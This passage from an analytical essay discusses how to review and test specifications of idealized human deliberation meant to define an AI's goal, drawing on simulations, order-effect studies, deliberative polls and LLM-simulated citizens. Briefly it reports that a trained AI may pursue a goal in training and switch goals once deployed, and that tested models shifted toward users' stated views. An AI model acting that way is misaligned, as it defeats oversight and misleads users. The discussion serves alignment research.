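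Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran groups of ten agents. When the agents started with different rules, they ended in close to ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same rule helped, but agents still diverged. They converged well only if they also considered the cases in the same order, had the same habits for resolving conflicts, and agreed on which features mattered most. Even then, small random differences could separate them, since an agent that used its preferred strategy 94% of the time used each of the others 2% of the time.

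In the simulation, deliberators with more firm intuitions agreed less, because every clash between an intuition and a rule gave them another choice to make. A drafter might expect the opposite, since intuitions restrict which principles deliberators can hold.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used a different model, in which the agent can see every sentence under discussion from the start. The agent has a set of commitments C and a theory T, and looks for the pair with the highest score:

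Z = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. Systematicity is high when the theory implies a lot from a few principles. Faithfulness measures how close the commitments are to the ones the agent started with.

Freivogel's example has four sentences:

- s₁: A judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters.
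- s₂: A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
- s₃: A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five workers.
- s₄: A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

The agent begins by accepting s₁, s₂ and s₃. The general principle s₄ would explain s₁ and s₃, but it contradicts s₂. In the simulation, the agent adopts s₄ and gives up s₂, so it ends up believing that the bystander must not divert the trolley.

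A rough calculation shows why, and how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose the agent compares adopting s₄ with keeping its three judgments as separate rules. The component scores are invented, but Freivogel tested both sets of weights.

| | Keep the three judgments | Adopt s₄ and drop s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 0.5 | 1 |
| Faithfulness | 1 | 0.75 |
| Z with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.825 | 0.975 |
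| Z with weights 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The agent adopts the single principle under the main weights, but keeps its initial judgment when faithfulness has more weight. Few readers would object to a specification that told participants to "look for simple principles while respecting their considered judgments". But the relative weight of those two aims could determine whether participants conclude that the bystander may divert the trolley.

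Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each linking seven sentences, and gave each set two random starting points. Of these 26,000 setups, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, in which the score is as high as possible and the theory accounts for exactly the commitments the agent holds. In 10,440 of those 13,621 setups (77%), the agent could reach only one full equilibrium. In the other 23%, the agent could end in different places from the same starting point, because two adjustments sometimes scored equally well and the program chose between them at random.

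Different starting points mattered more. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had a single full equilibrium, but the two agents reached the same one in only 648 of those pairs (27%).

Agreement still rose. Freivogel also counted how many pairs of positions were compatible, meaning that someone could accept both without contradiction, and the share rose from 7% to 31%. But reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. The results again depended on the weights. Compatibility rose from 18% to 57% with the most weight on systematicity, but only from 13% to 23% with the most weight on faithfulness.

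In a further test, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, with only 22 different final positions among them. Reflection therefore ruled out most combinations of views. But in all 30 sets, every sentence survived in at least one final position and its opposite survived in another. A party that wanted a particular sentence accepted could therefore always have found a starting point that led to that result.

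Some results in these models didn't need a simulation. Baumgaertner and Lassiter worked out by counting that cases with five features allow 128 non-trivial equilibria. They could also see that agents who change only their tolerance can end up in very few states. A careful reader can often use this kind of reasoning to find which conclusions a deliberation could reach, but it is much harder to work out how likely each conclusion is without running the deliberation.

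The models probably exaggerate some kinds of disagreement because their agents never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared their progress would agree much more often. Real people can also reopen earlier decisions. But Freivogel notes that a realistic question could easily involve more than a hundred sentences, which would allow about 5 × 10^47 positions and many more ties.

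### Reactions that the text does not contain

An agent in these simulations is a few lines of code, so someone with enough time could work out everything it will do. The participants in a deliberation specification are people, whom the text usually identifies without describing. QACI, for example, identifies its participant as whoever sat at a certain computer on a certain day. That text may fit both a person who would change their mind if the readings came in a different order and a person who would not. If so, no proof from the text alone can show whether order matters, however powerful the computer.

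Christiano's formalization comes closer to including the missing facts, because it uses scans of the person's brain. But a reviewer can't tell from a scan how the person would respond to an argument about animal welfare. The information would become usable only after somebody built and ran the model.

In studies published in 2012 and 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether experts react to cases in the same way whatever order they see them in. They showed professional philosophers two versions of the trolley problem. In one, Jane can save five people only by pushing a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar. In the other, Vicki can save them by flipping a switch that sends the boxcar toward one person instead.

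Of the philosophers who read about the push first, 73% rated the two actions as morally equivalent, compared with 54% of those who read about the switch first. The order also affected their later support for the doctrine of double effect, a general principle that many people take to imply that pushing is worse. In the push-first group, 46% supported it, compared with 62% in the switch-first group. A review would report this as a sensitivity to order of 19 percentage points for the cases and 16 for the principle.

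Philosophers with PhDs who specialised in ethics were no less susceptible, and the same was true in the later study of those who said they already knew the cases or had a stable opinion. Asking participants to reflect and making them wait at least 15 seconds before answering didn't reduce the effect either.

Critics objected that people may learn something from the first case that properly changes their view of the second, but this doesn't explain the difference over the principle, since everyone had read both cases by then. The setting is a better reason for caution. The typical participant spent 40 seconds on the first scenario and 34 on the second, and nobody knows whether a year of discussion would remove the effect or build on it. Most of the philosophers may also have been unaffected, since a 19-point difference requires only about a fifth of them to change their answers, and a specification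 based on one person would depend on whether that person was one of those who changed.

AI models have a similar weakness, which matters if they advise the participants or play their parts. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of early 2026 on 200 moral dilemmas without an obvious right answer. Each model received 60 versions of each dilemma, for a total of 48,000 simulated conversations. Every version included one reason for an action and one against it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the four, also scored all the advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

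Changing the order of the two reasons reversed the advice in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. On average, the models tended to favor the reason given last, but this shift was significant only when the reasons were in separate messages. Splitting the same reasons across two messages instead of one changed the judgment in 10% to 24% of cases, while small talk about the weather had no effect.

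These results suggest that spreading the evidence over several sessions could make its order matter more, at least for AI participants, so a drafter's choice of how many sessions to hold may be more than a matter of convenience. The exact percentages are less certain, because Tennant and colleagues used only one random seed per model and some of the reversals may be chance. Chance alone would not explain why all four models favoured the later reason.

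### The program that somebody builds

Even if reviewers correctly predict how the deliberation described in the text would go, the AI may end up following a different one. For example, both simulations started from the same short philosophical description, that people adjust their principles and judgments until the two agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter note that both versions satisfy this description, so a reviewer who saw only the description would have approved both. But only one program lets an agent postpone a hard case. One also lets agents abandon any commitment for a higher score, while the other never lets them reopen a case.

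Programmers also have to settle what the specification doesn't mention. Freivogel's program breaks ties at random, which let researchers see that some starting points had several possible endings. A programmer might instead have made the agent always take the first option on the list. The program would then give the same answer every time and look consistent, but whoever wrote the list would be deciding the ties.

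A reviewer can compare written code with the specification line by line, but can't do this for an AI that learned its behaviour through training. Melo and colleagues explain that such an AI may not pursue even a perfectly specified goal. A large model could pursue the goal during training and then switch to a different one once people start using it, and rereading the specification wouldn't reveal this.

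### Predicting the deliberation instead of running it

The AI may never run the deliberation. It can instead estimate what the participants would conclude and act on that estimate, which is how Christiano's proposal is meant to work while the AI is still weak. A systematic error in the estimate then has the same effect on the AI's behaviour as a biased clause in the specification.

For example, suppose the deliberation would choose A half the time and B half the time. Suppose also that the AI wrongly predicts B in 5% of the cases where the deliberation would choose A, and wrongly predicts A in 20% of the cases where it would choose B. The AI will then predict A in 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 57.5% of all cases. This favours A by 7.5 percentage points, although every clause of the specification may be neutral and the AI is right 87.5% of the time.

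Prediction can also miss a sensitivity in the real deliberation. If the AI ignores the order of readings, it will predict the same conclusion for both orders, so the drafter's choice of order won't affect what it does. The result might be fairer than a full run, but only by accident, and a more accurate predictor would bring the bias back. Reviewers therefore can't assume that an order effect they measured in people will have the same size, or even the same direction, when an AI predicts the deliberation.

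There is reason to expect an AI's predictions of a deliberation to err more in some directions than in others. Three of the four models that Tennant and colleagues tested moved toward the user's stated view, by 2% to 6.5% on average. If an AI predicted a deliberation partly from what it would conclude itself, it might carry over this tendency and its preference for the latest argument. It might then overestimate how often participants defer to whoever states an opinion first, or to whoever speaks last.

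Christiano later acknowledged a related problem with the 2012 proposal. An AI might become powerful without being able to reason about such an abstract definition, and the hypothetical people in it are very unlike real ones. A later version asks about people living in the real world under an AI's protection, on the theory that any AI able to gain power should already be good at predicting them. A reader objected that the chain of questions could lead to someone in a very unlikely future. Gaining power requires predicting likely futures, so an AI might have no particular skill at predicting unlikely ones. Christiano then proposed choosing people as similar as possible to those who will exist. This should reduce the prediction errors, but it doesn't show in which direction the remaining errors are biased.

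### Writing a specification that people can prove things about

The best argument against this pessimism is that drafters can build a specification from parts they already understand, instead of writing an arbitrary text and hoping to understand it. Melo and colleagues recommend starting from a few components with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property too, and people can build an unlimited number of different ones. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because nobody has to judge systems built in any other way. Machine-checked proofs would make the approach more practical for long specifications.

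Melo and colleagues also describe two simple devices. A counter stops the process after a fixed number of steps, so that it always produces a result. A filter examines each output and replaces a forbidden one with a safe default. If the parties have listed conclusions that nobody should accept, such as a decision to torture a minority, a drafter can use a filter to prove that the AI will never act on them, whoever the participants are. Melo and colleagues admit that the hard part is writing the filter's test.

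A filter can't remove most of the biases in a review because it evaluates one conclusion at a time. If conclusions A and B are both acceptable, the filter will let A through whether 60% of runs reach it or 45%.

A different construction can remove the effect of reading order. Suppose there are three readings, which participants can read in six orders. The specification could call for six deliberations, one for each order, with identical copies of the participants, and average the resulting scores. Rearranging the reading list would only relabel the same six deliberations, so the average would stay exactly the same. A reviewer can prove this without knowing anything about the participants.

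The number of deliberations rises quickly with the number of readings, since ten readings have 3,628,800 possible orders. The drafter could draw a few orders at random instead, which would keep the list from favouring anyone but would let chance affect the result. Either way, the proof applies only to the order of the readings. Whoever chose the three readings may have picked ones that favour the same side, and all six deliberations would then share that bias.

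When a property depends on how people react, reviewers can still prove a conditional version of it. In a vote between two options, each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. So if a different reading order would make at most 5% of participants switch, any lead of more than 10 percentage points will stand. Someone then has to find out whether 5% is realistic. If the participants were as changeable as the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied, at least 19% would switch, and only a lead of more than 38 points could be safe.

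## Trial runs with people and with simulated people

Somebody has to hold the deliberation with both reading orders to learn whether 5% or 19% of participants would switch sides. A trial run can measure a sensitivity that nobody could find by reading the specification, but the reviewers then have to argue that the full run would behave the same way.

### Designing a trial run

The basic trial compares the specification with one neutral variant. Suppose the parties have agreed that the order of two reports shouldn't matter. The reviewers recruit participants, randomly assign them to groups, and toss a coin for each group to decide which report it reads first. Everything else stays the same, including the moderators' instructions and the time allowed. If the reviewers changed the voting rule as well, they couldn't tell which change had affected the result.

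Tossing a coin to decide which order each group gets protects against differences that nobody thought of. If all the groups with one order met in spring and all the others in autumn, the effect of a summer news story could be mistaken for an effect of order. Someone other than the drafter should toss the coin.

Before the first run, the reviewers also settle what they will count, which should be the conclusion in the form the AI receives. If the specification ends in a majority vote, they count which option won rather than average opinion, because average opinion can shift without changing any group's verdict, and a tiny shift can change many verdicts when the groups are closely divided.

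One set of runs can test two features. For each run, the reviewers toss one coin to choose the reading order and another to choose, say, whether participants meet in person or online. About half of the runs have each order and about half have each setting, so every run counts in both comparisons. This works as long as neither feature changes the effect of the other. Detecting such an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size, which is a serious obstacle for a specification with 28 pairs of parts that might interact.

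### How many runs it takes

Suppose option A wins 50% of runs under one version and 60% under the other. The number of runs needed per version is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Here the result is (1.379 + 0.588)² / 0.01, or about 390.

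| Shift in how often A wins | Runs per version | People needed for both versions, in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,565 | 31,300 |
| 50% to 60% | 390 | 7,800 |
| 50% to 65% | 170 | 3,400 |
| 50% to 70% | 93 | 1,860 |

Each group counts as one observation, because its members hear the same arguments, influence each other, and deliver a single verdict. With 39 groups of ten under each version, a reviewer has 390 people per version but only 39 verdicts, and the chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% is about one in seven. A reviewer who tried to save money on runs by counting the 390 people as independent would get false alarms, because one persuasive speaker can sway a whole group.

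A trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Even if A wins equally often in 390 runs of each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points. If the parties agreed to tolerate a difference of only 2 points, they would need about 4,800 runs per version to show that the specification meets that limit.

### Trials with people

Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of a clause from a deliberation specification. The evidence from people comes from public deliberations and experiments that lasted between half an hour and a weekend.

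The closest thing to a test of reading order is a deliberative poll held in March 2002. Over a weekend, 132 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment they built into the poll. They randomly divided the participants into sixteen groups. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. Participants gave their opinions by telephone beforehand, again after the first session, and again on Sunday after a session on both questions.

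The scale ran from −1 (towns keep all their revenue) to 1 (towns share it voluntarily or with state incentives). The groups that discussed revenue sharing first moved from −0.15 to 0.16 by the middle of Saturday. The groups that started with the airport stayed near −0.08, then rose to 0.23 once they had discussed revenue sharing too. By Sunday the two sets of groups were at 0.25 and 0.23. The order of topics strongly affected when people changed their minds but had little visible effect on their final views.

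How much the order of topics matters therefore depends on the stopping rule. At the midpoint, voluntary sharing would have beaten every other option in the groups that had discussed revenue sharing, while state incentives would have won in the others. By Sunday, voluntary sharing won in both sets of groups. A specification that stopped at Saturday lunchtime would have been highly sensitive to topic order, and a reviewer who tested order only over the full weekend would have missed this.

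Sixteen groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect on the final result. On the airport, the two sets of groups started 0.08 apart on a similar scale and ended 0.19 apart. The increase of 0.11 is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

The weekend also made cyclical votes like the one over pizza toppings less likely. Majority votes can't cycle if everyone's ranking fits along a single line, which here ran from local control to compulsory sharing. The largest group whose rankings fitted the same line grew from 52% to 80% of participants.

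Opinions about the airport moved much less (0.11) than opinions about revenue sharing (0.36). Farrar and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and seven on revenue sharing. A trial run on a question that participants have already argued about may therefore make every clause look harmless, but the questions that an AI's goal has to settle are mostly unfamiliar.

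In a larger trial, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*) varied what people did before a discussion. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance), or live facial recognition by police. For seven minutes beforehand, some participants talked to an AI chatbot that asked about their reasons and their opponents' reasons. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The researchers correctly used the group as the unit of analysis when they compared the discussions.

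Discussions after the chatbot were better, according to an AI judge that scored how well people justified their views and how they treated opposing ones. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, and the improvement came from groups whose members disagreed. But participants' opinions moved in the same average direction and by about the same amount overall on a seven-point scale: 0.73 with the chatbot, 0.76 with writing and 0.79 with the video. As in New Haven, the difference was in when opinions moved. During the seven minutes, 30% of chatbot users changed their answer, compared with 17% of those watching the video, who then moved more during the discussion.

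A drafter could therefore defend a clause on guided reflection as an improvement that doesn't visibly bias the result. The defence is weaker if the deliberation stops early, or if a different chatbot asks leading questions, since Li and colleagues designed theirs to be neutral. The result is also a reason not to judge a specification by the quality of its discussions, since quality rose while opinions ended up much the same.

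### Who is in the room

Membership seems to have stronger effects, though they vary with the setting. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder became more liberal on all three, and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Researchers use the term "group polarization" for this shift further toward the side a group already favoured.

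Deliberative polls don't usually have this effect. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 polls. The group's average opinion moved toward the nearer extreme in only 45% of them, and the mean movement was slightly toward the middle. Groups didn't drift toward the views of their male, richer or better-educated members either. Individual groups still moved in both directions, which is another reason not to judge a specification by a single run.

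Sunstein (2000) had already attributed the lack of polarization in these polls to their setting, in which participants receive material presenting the competing claims. But the polls also have mixed groups and trained moderators, so comparing them with the Colorado study can't show which of these differences matters. Like-minded groups don't always become more extreme. *Deliberation and Polarization* describes an experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a refugee organisation. The experiment varied the mix of opinions and the voting rule, and deliberation moved the divisions toward a fair split.

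The Colorado groups may be the better comparison for a specification like Christiano's, where one modelled person can create colleagues by copying themselves. Copies of one person are about as like-minded as a group can be. Copying people isn't possible in a trial run, but researchers could compare groups with very similar views to mixed groups, using the same readings and moderators.

### Repeating an assembly on one question

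Governments rarely hold the same assembly twice, so little is known about how often a second one would reach a different conclusion. The closest thing to a repeated assembly in Luskin and colleagues' collection is a set of three American polls from 1996 on how to meet future electricity needs. They had 216, 230 and 232 participants, and each took place in a different power company's service area.

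Three results are too few to estimate an outcome distribution well. If an assembly had a 60% chance of favouring option A and a 40% chance of favouring B, three assemblies would all agree 28% of the time. Even if all three chose A, the true chance of A could be as low as 37%, since three assemblies would then still all choose A about 5% of the time. The three polls also sampled different populations, so any disagreement between them might reflect local conditions.

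The small groups within one assembly are a cheaper substitute, and each poll had about fifteen of them. But the groups usually question the same experts. If one expert is unusually persuasive, opinion shifts the same way in every group, and fifteen groups may provide little more information than one.

### Simulated citizens

Trials on the scale shown in the table are expensive. The New Haven poll paid each participant $200, and at that rate 7,800 people would cost $1.56 million, not including moderators. Using AI models to play the participants would be far cheaper, and reviewers could repeat the trials thousands of times.

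*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated participants behave like a real public. The study used six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each model played 640 Korean citizens, whose profiles gave their age, sex, education, region and life story. In these roles, it answered eight questions from national surveys on the environment and the low birth rate.

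The simulated citizens' answers differed from real Koreans' answers by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. For example, almost every citizen played by GPT-6-sol preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave pay, while only 61% of real respondents did. In 110 comparisons where one demographic group favoured a policy more than another group did in the real survey, GPT-6-sol reproduced the direction of the difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times. Detailed life stories worked no better than four demographic facts. The average gap was 31 points with the full story, 30 with the four facts and 41 with no profile.

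The simulated citizens were also too alike. On the original survey questions, which had eight or nine options, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose an identical pair of options almost half the time, compared with 4% to 8% of the time for two real people. A simulated assembly of 100 may therefore contain only a few distinct points of view, even if its members have varied demographic profiles.

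### Whether simulated participants influence each other

Jang and colleagues then put the citizens in groups of six, three on each side of a question, for three rounds of discussion. The transcripts look like real deliberation. Participants gave reasons, answered one another more as the discussion went on, and often changed sides.

To see what caused the changes, the researchers repeated the exercise with a "sealed monologue", which is unrelated to a sealed deliberation. Each participant spoke for three rounds as before but saw only its own earlier statements. Depending on the model, 39% to 44% of participants still changed sides, compared with 41% to 50% in the discussions. For five of the six models, the average number of participants on each side at the end differed between the monologues and the discussions by no more than half a participant out of six.

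The other speakers had some influence. When the researchers compared individual groups, a discussion and a monologue differed by 0.2 to 0.6 participants more than two monologues did. For several models, the influence was greatest on whether to rely on penalties or voluntary action to protect the environment, the one question that divided GPT-6-sol's citizens. But most of the changes in answers occurred even without other speakers' arguments. Some occurred without any argument, since asking the same question again changed 5% to 30% of the answers.

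Reviewers can't separate these causes by reading a transcript. A simulated participant may write that a colleague's point has persuaded it and then adopt the position it would have reached alone. Scoring the discussion doesn't help either, because the monologues scored at least as well as the discussions for their reasons, their respect for other views and their attention to the common good. Groups in which nobody changed sides also scored at least as well as the others on most measures. To show that discussion influenced a participant, reviewers need a monologue for comparison, and repeated monologues to measure how much positions vary by chance. Farrar and colleagues' midpoint survey provided a similar comparison for people. Opinions on the airport had moved by then even in groups that hadn't yet discussed it, which suggests that reading and talking at home caused much of the change.

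Simulated participants seem to attend mostly to their own words. When the researchers added one line saying which side a participant supported, the share who changed sides fell from about half to between 0% and 27%. The researchers also showed participants an argument against their position before asking for an opinion, and varied only the argument's supposed source. GPT-6-sol's participants switched 93% of the time when the argument appeared as their own last statement, 75% when it had no source, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to a fellow participant. Participants who discount their peers this heavily can't fairly test a specification that relies on people persuading each other.

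This adds to a 2024 result that Jang and colleagues cite. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that simulated partisans drifted during debates toward the underlying model's default position, whatever their assigned role.

### The Shin-Kori poll

The strongest test used a real deliberation with a known result. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated participants from the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of people who answered the first survey. The simulated group matched the real panel's mix of initial opinions, sex and age. Its members read a short summary of each side's case and talked in 83 groups of six.

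The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
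| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel stayed near 59% and recommended resuming construction, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. Reviewers who took the six models' agreement as confirmation would have been confident in the wrong result.

When asked directly, all six models could already give the real outcome, which was that the panel recommended resuming construction. Replacing the plant's name with a fictional one moved three models further from the real result and brought none more than 2 points closer.

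Telling each simulated participant how the real person had first answered brought the final figures closer, to between 43% and 54%. But this mostly worked because the simulated participants took whichever side they were given. When the real person's answer differed from the one the simulated participant would have chosen after reading the summaries, 88% to 100% of the simulated participants ended on the side they were given.

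When two groups of real respondents, such as supporters of different parties, differed by more than 5 points at the start, the models put them in the correct order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. But the models' figures were off by an average of 10 to 32 points per group.

Simulated trials may mislead a review even though it needs only the difference between two versions, and an error common to both would cancel out. The information stage gives rough evidence of this. Reading about the issue raised support for resuming by 2 points in the real panel but lowered it in five of the six simulated ones, by up to 28 points. If the models get the direction of such a change wrong, they may also get the direction of an order effect wrong.

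The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The real panel had presentations, study materials and a three-day session with experts and moderators, while the simulated participants had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. The models also ran with their reasoning switched off. Stronger models with fuller profiles might do better, but they should pass a test like this one before reviewers rely on them.

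### What simulated panels are good for

Simulated participants can still help reviewers find arguments. In Jang and colleagues' discussions, participants played by GPT-6-sol gave about 2.3 distinct reasons each in their first turn and 4.1 by the end, and most gave reasons for both sides. A competing-party auditor could search such transcripts for considerations missing from the reading list, then ask real people whether those considerations matter. Jang and colleagues had no survey of people's arguments for comparison, so they couldn't test how well the simulated arguments cover the ones real people make.

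Simulated groups can also improve a text for its intended readers. In *Plurals*, Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2025) tested simulated focus groups in three experiments. Real members of the intended audience preferred the focus groups' text to a single model's direct answer in 75% of trials. Ashkinaze and colleagues don't offer their system as a substitute for human deliberation.

An inexpensive simulated rehearsal can also expose practical gaps. If a simulated group deadlocks and the specification has no rule for deadlock, the drafter has found a gap to fix, even if real people would not have deadlocked on the same question.

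Simulated panels also provide direct evidence about full runs in which the AI predicts the deliberation by simulating the participants, much as Jang and colleagues did. An AI that acted for the panel in 2017 by following such a prediction would have halted construction of the reactors, which the panel wanted to finish. If a specification relies on prediction, reviewers should therefore test the predictor on past deliberations with known results, preferably ones absent from its training data, and report the direction of its errors.

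### From a trial to the full run

A trial run lasts days and uses small groups of ordinary people. The full run may differ in length, participants and group size, and each change affects a different part of the evidence.

**Time.** In New Haven, the difference between the two orders nearly vanished within a day. It might do so in any deliberation that lasts long enough, but an early difference can also reinforce itself, for example if the first group to gain a majority chooses the later readings. Suppose a change of order creates a 10-point gap, and each further day of discussion either shrinks or widens it by 5%. After three days the gap is 8.6 or 11.6 points. A trial with 390 runs per version can't distinguish these, because its margin of error is 7 points. After 30 days the gap is 2 or 43 points.

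Reviewers can hold trials of several lengths, such as one, three and ten days, and see whether the gap grows. If it grows, they have good reason to change the clause, but a shrinking gap is only mildly reassuring about a deliberation that lasts centuries, since participants could change their own procedure in ways that wouldn't come up in a ten-day trial. The available research on lasting effects doesn't show what happens when deliberation continues for that long. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that people who had deliberated for a weekend still voted differently from a control group about a year later, but they hadn't kept deliberating during that year.

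QACI's basic unit is easier to test because it is one person's day at a computer, which a trial can copy almost exactly. The difficulty comes from chaining the days together. If reviewers watched 300 trial days and never saw anyone lose track of the original question, the true rate could still be about 1% a day. At that rate, a chain of 100 days would have a 63% chance that someone loses track at least once.

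**Ability.** No trial has used people who know far more or think far faster than anyone alive, as CEV requires. Expertise is a poor substitute, and the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's studies were still influenced by the order of presentation. Weak evidence suggests that knowledge makes opinions more stable. The published version of *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects* (2010) reports a correlation of −0.61, across seven deliberative polls, between participants' prior knowledge and how far their opinions moved. But seven polls is a small sample, and stable opinions might be entrenched mistakes. Enhanced participants might also notice a bias in the reading list and correct for it, or they might find more persuasive arguments for the side it favours.

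Reviewers can at least vary the help that participants get, from no assistant to a simple chatbot like Li and colleagues' to a strong AI research assistant. If sensitivity falls steadily as the help improves, that is some evidence about greater enhancements, but not strong evidence, because a person with a better assistant still has an ordinary memory and gets tired.

Small trials can badly understate how much a procedural detail, such as reading order, would sway a large deliberation that ends in a majority vote. Suppose everyone votes independently, and each participant has a 48% chance of voting for A under one reading order and a 52% chance under the other. In groups of nine, A wins about 45% of the time under the first order and 55% under the second, so the sensitivity is 10 points. With 1,001 people, A wins about 10% of the time under the first order and 90% under the second, so the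 sensitivity is about 79 points. With billions of people, the reading order would decide the result almost every time.

Reviewers should record individual votes as well as verdicts, and use them to calculate what the combining rule would produce in a full-size deliberation. The calculation may be wrong if it assumes that people vote independently, because people who talk to each other don't. A billion people can't all talk to one another, so large deliberations also need committees, representatives or summaries. Whoever writes the summaries could have an influence that a trial with a single small group wouldn't reveal.

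Of the three, size allows the most reliable extrapolation from a trial to the full run, because part of the extrapolation is arithmetic, and ability allows the least reliable. In either case, the report on a trial should give the sensitivity at the scale tested separately from any estimate for the full run, and state the assumptions behind that estimate so that an opposing auditor can challenge them.

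### Simulations detailed enough to matter

Reviewers could avoid many of these problems by simulating the participants in much greater detail, perhaps with a working model of each brain. But that would raise the moral question of whether the simulated participants are people. Jang and colleagues write in their ethics statement that "Simulated participants are not people", and few would dispute this for a language model with a five-line profile. The claim would be harder to defend for a model that remembers a childhood, gets lonely and reasons like the person it simulates.

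The number of runs makes this more serious. Detecting a 10-point shift in groups of ten would mean creating 7,800 simulated participants and, presumably, switching them off afterwards. Some variants might be unpleasant by design, such as a test of whether isolation changes people's conclusions. If the participants are conscious, reviewers would be subjecting thousands of them to treatment that a research ethics committee would probably not allow for even one human volunteer.

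Yudkowsky's worry about conscious simulations in CEV also applies to the review. The detail that would make a simulated participant a reliable substitute for a real one may also give it a claim to protection. Until people can better judge whether it does, reviewers should use real volunteers where they can, and otherwise the least detailed simulation that answers the question. The parties should also agree in advance on a maximum level of detail for all trials, even if this leaves some sensitivities unmeasured.

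## When to stop reviewing and what to check during the run

A review that has to leave some sensitivities unmeasured has no natural end, because more reading or another trial might always reveal another fault or bias. Before stopping, the convener needs a rough estimate of how many faults remain in the text. The people who rely on the specification need to know what the reviewers could not check, and they need safeguards during the full run in case the review missed something.

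### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Since 1992, software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many faults a document contains, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Two teams read the document separately, and a fault that both report counts as a recaptured animal.

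Suppose one team reports 12 faults and the other reports 10, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about half of the faults that exist. If its 10 faults are half of the total, the total is 20. In general, the estimate is

N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of faults the teams report and m is the number they have in common. Here 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about four remain.

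With such small numbers the estimate is rough, and *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends giving a range instead of a single number. A standard approximation puts the total number of faults in this example between about 14 and 25. The teams already know of 16, so zero to nine could remain.

The estimate also depends on who decides that two findings describe the same fault. If the adjudicator matches 4 findings instead of 6, the estimate rises to 30 faults, with 18 known and 12 missing. If the adjudicator matches 8, it falls to 15, with 14 known and one missing. Someone with no interest in stopping early should match the findings, by clause, direction and mechanism, before anyone does the calculation. The text also has to stay frozen until both teams finish. If the drafter repairs a fault after the first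 team reports it, the second team can't find it, and the overlap shrinks.

### How well the method has worked

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested several versions of the method on data from the NASA developers whose reading Basili and colleagues had studied. The researchers had planted the faults, so they knew the true total for each document, which ranged from 15 to 29. Six to eight people had read each document. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of a given size from these readers and compared the resulting estimates with the true totals.

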